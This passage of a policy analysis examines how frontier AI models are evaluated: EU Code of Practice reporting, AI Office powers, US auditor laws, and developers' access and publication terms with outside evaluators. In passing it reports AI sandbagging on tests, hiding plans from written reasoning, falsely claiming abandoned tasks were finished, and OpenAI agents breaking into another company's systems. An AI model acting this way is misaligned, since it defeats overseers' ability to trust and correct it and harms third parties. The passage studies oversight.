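Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models once these are on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similar models applies here too, but the one for failed searches doesn't. Developers must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. The access gives researchers another way to evaluate these models, although their findings come too late to affect the original decision to release.

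### The Model Report and the decision to release

The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must also describe the tests, the scoring, and the access and resources that each evaluation team had, and include outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must show which exemption applied.

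For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help an official understand a test but are a weak check on its quality. If a software fault had spoiled one run in twenty, five random samples would miss it about 77 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and in important cases it probably should.

The developer must provide the report by the time it releases the model. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Code therefore lets a developer release its model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for officials to review the evidence and approve the release. The AI Office may find a serious weakness only when the public is already using the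 model.

The developer decides whether to release a model. Signatories to the Code promise not to go ahead if a model's risks are unacceptable, and to withdraw a model if necessary. They also write the criteria for what is acceptable, within some limits set by the Code. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also add a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Two companies could still set quite different levels and accept different risks.

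### What signing the Code changes

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, slightly fewer than in December 2025. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models fall into the systemic-risk class, so the number of signatories overstates its practical reach.

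A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show that it does so by "alternative adequate means". It might present its own testing procedure and argue that the procedure satisfies the clause. It can reject particular measures in the Code, including external evaluation, but it gets less legal certainty and probably has to explain more. Officials will very likely compare its approach with the Code, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted the Code as adequate.

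Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would have required the AI Office to start by assuming that a company following the Code obeys the Act.

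The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission must instead assess whether the Code covers the duties in the Act, monitor how well it achieves its aims and publish its view of the Code's adequacy. This changes little for current signatories but matters more for companies that have refused to sign, because the Commission has lost one way to extend the Code's detailed rules to them.

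Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments about whether the Code will change practice outside Europe. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation only to Europeans, at little extra cost. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will adopt them worldwide because separate versions would be too expensive. The second argument seems stronger for testing and the first for reporting. If an outside evaluator finds a dangerous ability and the developer removes it, users in other countries benefit too, but their governments don't automatically receive the Model Report.

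### The Commission's power to run its own evaluations

The EU can also test a model itself. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis in the American legal publication Lawfare, describes three enforcement powers designed to escalate. The AI Office can request documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Article 93 then lets the Commission demand corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Companies that give incomplete or misleading information, or don't provide access for an evaluation, face fines.

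The power to evaluate took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act. The developers' own duties had begun a year earlier. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from SCL, a British society for technology law, says the AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from 2026 but against existing ones only from 2027.

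The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the documents obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on AI models. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board first. The AI Office can do the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the official evaluator.

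Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to a model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to state its reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The article doesn't expressly mention the model's weights or a version without safeguards. Its general wording is probably broad enough to cover both, but a developer could dispute that until after the deadline.

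Article 92 doesn't specify a method or a minimum length for the Commission's evaluations. It requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts that set out the detailed arrangements, including how it selects and involves independent experts. These rules largely determine how useful the evaluations are in practice. Officials could check a developer's claims properly if the rules guaranteed them access to the least restricted version of the model and enough time to test it. With rules that only repeat the statute, they might have to negotiate access at the start of each evaluation.

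The AI Office also needs people who can run or supervise the tests. The Omnibus requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law doesn't provide the money.

The same regulation gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can inspect the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. These powers cover the Act's rules for systems, not the evaluation duty in Article 55. If officials had doubts about a company's chatbot, they could visit its European offices, but to check whether the company had properly evaluated the underlying model, they would have to start by requesting documents.

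## Who evaluates: developers, hired firms, state institutes and licensed auditors

In the EU, a developer picks its own outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, but the Commission can appoint different ones under Article 92. Who chooses matters because an evaluator that relies on a developer for its next contract or its next chance to test a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

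Developers run many of the tests themselves and invite outside organisations to run others. A few governments have institutes that test models. American legislators have begun to write rules for professional AI auditors, although the main rules don't take effect until 2028 or 2029.

### Developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that companies typically assess a model in two stages. Internal teams first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon. The second stage follows only if it does. The company then adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

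When a developer evaluates its own model, it selects and pays the testers, who are its employees, and then judges the result. These testers know the model far better than anyone else, including how the company trained it, how earlier versions behaved and where the weak spots probably are. They can also test a half-trained model at any time without negotiating for access.

The two-stage process gives developers a reason to be satisfied with a low score, because crossing a threshold means more work, more expense and perhaps a later release. This can affect the outcome even if nobody is dishonest. A team will probably look for a bug in the test after an alarming score, but may not after a reassuring one. Over many tests, the team would correct more of the errors that make a model look dangerous than of those that make it look safe.

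The Forum partly addresses this problem. It recommends that outsiders repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, and gives the example of a model that narrowly misses the threshold for autonomous AI research. It would also let a company's own staff do some of the more independent work if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that ran the original tests. A separate internal team may well notice a colleague's mistake, but it is a weaker check on wishful thinking about a release because its members have the same employer and may own shares in the company.

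### Outside organisations that developers invite

Companies bring in outsiders for quite different jobs, which the Forum divides into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may repeat a test, review its design, or read the full argument from the results to the release decision. Repeating a test can expose coding errors or show that slightly rewording the questions changes the score. But it is expensive, and the developer may refuse to share techniques it considers secret. A design review costs less but can't catch a fault that appears only when the test runs. An assessor who reads only the argument learns how the documents describe the safeguards, which may differ from how they work under attack.

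Assessors use their own methods to make the evaluation more robust. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who supervise it. Other assessors attack the safeguards as a criminal might.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. A biosecurity specialist might help design a test that the company then uses internally. This can greatly improve the test, but the specialist isn't checking any of the company's claims.

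A company that discloses outside involvement under California's SB 53 may be referring to any of these jobs. If it paid two biologists to write test questions, it could perhaps disclose that even if nobody outside the company had examined its conclusions. Readers would learn much more if the company had to say which job the outsiders did.

The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while one near or above a threshold might also benefit from robustness testing. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but it relies on the developer's own tests to show how near the threshold the model is. If poor elicitation makes a model look harmless, the developer will conclude that it needs only confirmation, and an outsider who repeats the test with the same elicitation will confirm the low score. An assessor using its own methods would be more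 likely to notice the problem, but the developer would not have invited one because the score was low.

Outside specialists often know things that a developer's staff don't, because they may have worked in a virology laboratory or been paid to break into corporate networks. Those who test several companies' models can also compare them. The developer usually selects the specialists, and either the developer or a charitable donor pays for their work.

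Refusing a developer's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. METR could therefore financially survive a quarrel with a developer, but it might lose the chance to test that developer's next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

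A large commercial firm depends less on any one evaluation contract, but it may have other business to protect. Accenture, which supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A critical report could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture may have kept the two teams separate, but outsiders cannot check.

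### State institutes

Researchers at the Oxford Martin School argue that the right organisation to develop an evaluation depends on the risk. A good test of whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon, for example, may require facts that governments keep secret, and a published test could itself help an attacker. The Forum also says that companies may lack the necessary data or expertise in classified fields. A state institute has a clear advantage in such cases. It has much less of one in testing whether a customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds, because the company that deploys the chatbot has the customers' complaints.

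The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, get access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

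These agreements determine much of what the institutes can do. A developer that signs one decides which models and versions to hand over, and can let the agreement lapse if it dislikes the results. An institute can tell the developer what it found, advise its own government and publish whatever the terms allow. It can't use the agreement to stop a release, whereas the EU's AI Office has legal powers to act on its findings.

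Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's fee. Much like METR, though, each still depends on the developer's cooperation. Governments can also bias an institute's judgement. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country might prefer that its institute didn't publish a damaging report about one of them, and a government in a trade dispute might welcome a harsh report on a foreign model. This bias is harder to detect when a finding rests on classified evidence that outsiders can't check.

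State institutes therefore seem most useful for risks where secret knowledge matters and least useful as the public's only check on a company. A legal right to obtain models would strengthen the institutes considerably, but it would not protect them from their own governments.

### Licensed auditors

Several new American measures would give part of the job of evaluating AI models to a regulated profession of auditors. An auditor might never test a model, so these measures don't all lead to more model evaluation.

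| Measure | Who vets the auditor | Must a developer hire one? | What the auditor examines | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | No public body | Yes, every year | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own safety framework | From January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | A state agency designates auditors | No | The risks of an AI system or model | Agency criteria due by January 2028 |
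| California, AB 1405 | A state agency registers auditors without endorsing them | No | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law | From January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audit | No licence required | Yes | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), assessment of very large developers | The US Commerce Department licenses verifiers | The bill provides for it as a separate check | Whether the developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment |

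#### Illinois: a compulsory audit without accredited auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which both Anthropic and OpenAI backed, in July 2026. The law closely resembles those of California and New York, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, identifies the independent audit as unique to Illinois.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers above the same thresholds as in California's SB 53, including annual revenue of more than $500 million, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

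The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but the Forum reported in 2025 that technical standards for frontier AI capability evaluations didn't exist, so an auditor will have some freedom to decide what good practice is.

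To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. It doesn't define a financial interest. Shares in the developer would surely count, but it's less clear whether a separate consulting contract would. The Act also doesn't stop an auditor from reviewing procedures it helped design, or from staffing the audit with people who recently worked for the developer. The auditor must, however, disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in its report.

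The auditor then examines whether the developer has met its duties under the main section of the Act. These duties include publishing a safety framework, following it, summarising the risk assessments for each new model and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

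The auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do, and the company writes most of those promises itself. If a developer's framework promised a test by outside hackers before every major release and the developer skipped it, the auditor would have to report a material deviation. The missing test would have little effect on the audit if the framework had never promised it.

Checking whether a developer's statement about a model's biological abilities is materially false may require testing the model. The Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and an ambitious auditor could argue that this includes the model. The developer could reply that "materials" means documents. A cautious auditor that wants to be hired again next year probably won't raise the issue.

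The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. A bad report doesn't block a release or automatically lead to a fine, but it would give the attorney general a good reason to investigate. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

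#### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire them

SB 813, one of two related laws California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for them by January 2028. An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Unlike Illinois, California thus gives officials a chance to examine an evaluator's methods before it starts work under the state's designation.

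The agency must consider whether an applicant has technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The organisation may charge that company reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work, lose their independence or have lapses in cybersecurity.

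Developers don't have to use these organisations, and the benefit of doing so is modest. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI system, the company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, but the injured person could still win.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original proposal would have given developers certified by an approved private body an affirmative defence, which can defeat certain liability claims even when the injured person proves the facts. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped both ideas. The final law carries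 less risk of giving careless companies legal protection, but few companies may choose to use it.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can write computer viruses probably wouldn't need to register.

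Registration is easier to get than a licence. The auditor provides its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and its operating procedure. The state publishes these with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who report it.

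The conflict rules in AB 1405 are considerably stronger than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
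- Nobody on the audit may seek or negotiate for a job with the company while it is under way.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day after the audit ends, so auditors who hope for a well-paid job at a developer still have a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from these conflict rules and from some of the rules on reports. This helps accounting firms enter the market, and their standards already cover independence. But their profession developed around financial records, and its standards include no guidance on how to judge a test of hacking ability.

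Under the rule on business relationships, if Accenture wanted to conduct a covered audit of Anthropic, it would have to consider whether promoting Anthropic's products would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It would find that question hard to avoid, whereas under the Illinois law it could argue that a sales partnership isn't a financial interest in Anthropic.

#### The FRONTIER Act: a licence that the government can revoke

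The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two levels of outside checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026.

Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include a well-funded start-up that sells very little, which the Illinois revenue test would miss.

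The bill provides for federally licensed, independent verification organisations to assess "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license an organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan. The plan must cover the organisation's benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would make a developer correct deficiencies.

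The licensed verifier would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, not just whether the company followed them. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult because a verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small and very uncertain chance of thousands of deaths, and the developer will almost certainly supply generous estimates of the benefits.

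The bill's best idea about incentives is that the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have adequate precautions. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. An evaluator normally has more to lose from annoying its client than from missing a danger, but under this rule it could lose its whole business if it missed one.

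Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that licensing several competing verifiers allows their methods to improve without the law prescribing one particular test. Competition could also lower standards if developers can choose the least demanding verifier. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier some reason to be strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax one might keep its licence for years without anyone discovering its mistakes. Officials would probably have to inspect verifiers' work regularly and repeat some of their tests.

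The bill is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of the month.

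If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. A federal audit duty looks more likely than it did a year ago, though it may not come from this bill. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its state law by complying with a federal one, provided the federal audit and incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent.

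### Are there enough evaluators?

Critics of compulsory audits argue that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The Forum also reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Citizen Portal reports that, at a committee hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust.

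Some of these critics have an interest in the outcome, since the Forum represents companies that would face the audits and the Chamber represents businesses. But the shortage is real, and a bad audit can do harm if it leads officials or customers to stop asking questions.

The reply is that the auditing profession will grow once somebody has to pay for audits, and that few firms will have a reason to train auditors if legislators wait until there are enough of them. A supporter of AB 1405 at the same hearing compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which businesses routinely rely on. Illinois also allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty, which gives firms time to recruit.

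METR's finances show that an evaluator can raise money quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. But a commitment may cover several years. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 figure. The increase is also weak evidence about whether compulsory audits would create a profession, because METR doesn't take fees from AI companies and its growth reflects donors' willingness to fund evaluation. Donors could lose interest, and a law that makes developers buy audits doesn't necessarily bring METR any money.

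The shortage is probably manageable for compliance audits like those Illinois requires. The state's law covers only very large developers. Even 15 such developers would need only 15 audits a year, and big accounting and consulting firms could staff those by hiring a few technical specialists. The first reports may be clumsy, but an auditor doesn't need to be able to design better tests to check whether a company ran the ones it promised.

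The argument about capacity is much stronger for hands-on evaluation. An evaluator that wants to test for help with biological weapons needs people who understand both virology and language models, and AI developers want to hire the same people. A legal duty can increase the money available for their salaries, but 18 months is too short to train a virologist. The FRONTIER Act may take some account of this shortage, since PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, mentions that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor the market's capacity.

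Evaluation firms also tend to develop the skills that the law creates demand for. If legislators require checks on whether companies follow their own procedures, firms will hire people who are good at that and will have little reason to build laboratories that can attack a model or measure how much it helps a novice. A legislature that wants more of those laboratories has to require hands-on testing or pay for it directly.

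The small number of customers is also a problem, because a specialist firm with only three clients can hardly afford to lose one. Large accounting firms depend less on any one client, but they are more likely to have other business with the developer. The state could address this by choosing the auditor itself and recovering the cost from the companies. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way.

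## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Even if a state chose the auditor and collected its fee, the auditor would still have to ask the developer for access to the model, the training records and the staff who remember what went wrong. The developer can use the access agreement to control what an outsider publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated agreements with several evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The terms differ so much that a reader can infer very little from the label "embedded evaluator" about how freely someone worked.

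### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. That is enough to prove a danger exists, for example if the model writes working attack code. Harmless answers are much weaker evidence that a danger is absent, because a filter may be hiding what the model can do.

Testing a version with fewer safeguards helps evaluators distinguish what a model can do from what its filters block. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) such versions in 2025, along with internal policy documents and access to the reasoning of the company's monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

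Evaluators also need access to the version with safeguards, because the public will use that one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem and cited its own external red-teaming as confirmation, but AISI couldn't confirm the fix because it couldn't properly test the final configuration.

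An evaluator who can read all of a model's written reasoning may learn why it behaved as it did. If a model fails a hacking test, the reasoning might show that it didn't know how to continue, or that it noticed the test and failed on purpose. The score would be the same in both cases. A transcript with no sign of deliberate failure is weaker evidence than one that shows it, because a model may be able to keep a plan out of its written reasoning.

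With access to the weights, an evaluator can measure how much retraining it takes to remove the model's refusals. This matters most if criminals might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them. The evaluator can also use interpretability methods, which examine the activity inside the model while it works. These might reveal signs that the model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

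Training records can show where a behaviour came from. Outside tests can measure how often a model claims to have finished tasks it abandoned, while the records might show that the training software rewarded these false claims. In that case, later models trained the same way will probably make them too. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents includes studying the training conditions, reading transcripts and interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

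Interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down, such as a test the team dropped or an alarm it learned to ignore. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But people misremember events, so interviews may be most useful for working out which records to request.

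Evaluators can also study how people use a model, though privacy limits what they see. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups, including METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude models. The researchers wrote their own questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the originals to check. The groups therefore tested their questions on a public set of conversations first, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the private conversations.

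### The case for deeper access, and the reply

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An evaluator who can only send queries has to search an almost unlimited number of inputs by trial and error. When they find a failure, they often can't tell what caused it or whether the developer's fix removed the cause. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

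Developers reply that every additional person with access can leak something. The weights of a leading model are valuable to competitors and dangerous if criminals get them, and an evaluator's computers may be easier to attack than the developer's. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but attackers evidently target evaluators.

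The companies also fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the talks. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

These are good reasons to control where and how evaluators work, but weaker reasons to keep the material from them. A pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 gave outside evaluators deep access under tight security. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They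 were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the building.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. MINT Research describes a secure computing method that lets an evaluator run a confidential biosecurity benchmark without revealing it. Google DeepMind researchers say that, in such a test, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation took just over a minute. The method works well for a fixed list of questions but doesn't help an evaluator who needs to read training records or interview an engineer.

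Trade secrets are harder to protect in a published report, because they may be the facts readers need to judge a model's risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at programming but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. The company would have a real commercial reason to keep the method secret. But if it left the method out of the report, readers would learn that the model hides mistakes without learning why, or whether the company still trains models that way.

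### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

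Both companies disputed this account, but neither ruled out all control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which leaves room for control over parts of them. It also said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

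More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September setting out the evaluators' minimum conditions. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses, as Tom's Guide reports.

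Earlier agreements show that there are many options between a company veto and complete freedom to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. They had no other editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement.

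The July pilot at OpenAI had more restrictive terms. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing on a subject or the company removed what they found. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

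An evaluator may hold back even when the company has no formal veto. METR and Redwood investigated July's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. They edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said, with unusual candor, that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced what they wrote and redacted. No contract term can fully remove that pressure while developers are free to refuse the next investigation.

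### Anthropic: Faculty and METR

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in September. Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The details of Faculty's access and reporting were unsettled at the time of the announcement.

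Accenture seems not to meet the open letter's condition on commercial ties. In a partnership announced in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and began developing products together. Even if Faculty works separately from this group, Accenture would struggle to call the partnership insignificant, since Anthropic called it a "major expansion". Anthropic also pays for Faculty's evaluation work.

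If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it may also have the right to approve Faculty's reports. Readers would have to rely on a report written by Anthropic's business partner, which Anthropic had paid for and approved. Faculty might do careful work, and its findings could be very useful inside Anthropic, but outsiders would have little reason to treat a favourable report as independent evidence.

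METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only for limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's architecture.

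METR can publicly describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it considers the redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the removed information (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). This discourages Anthropic from using a permitted category as a pretext. If METR announced that the company had removed something important as "architecture" and that it disagreed with the removal, journalists and legislators would know what to ask about.

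Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). An engineer who notices something odd can therefore tell METR without first checking whether it is allowed to know.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. METR, so far the only one in the highest tier, has employee-level access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish their results. What "independent evaluation at Anthropic" means therefore depends on the evaluator's tier.

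"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected METR to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. His objection is a good reason not to read METR's silence on a subject as approval, but METR's findings still matter because six people with good access can discover a serious fault.

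### OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the evaluation, they get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

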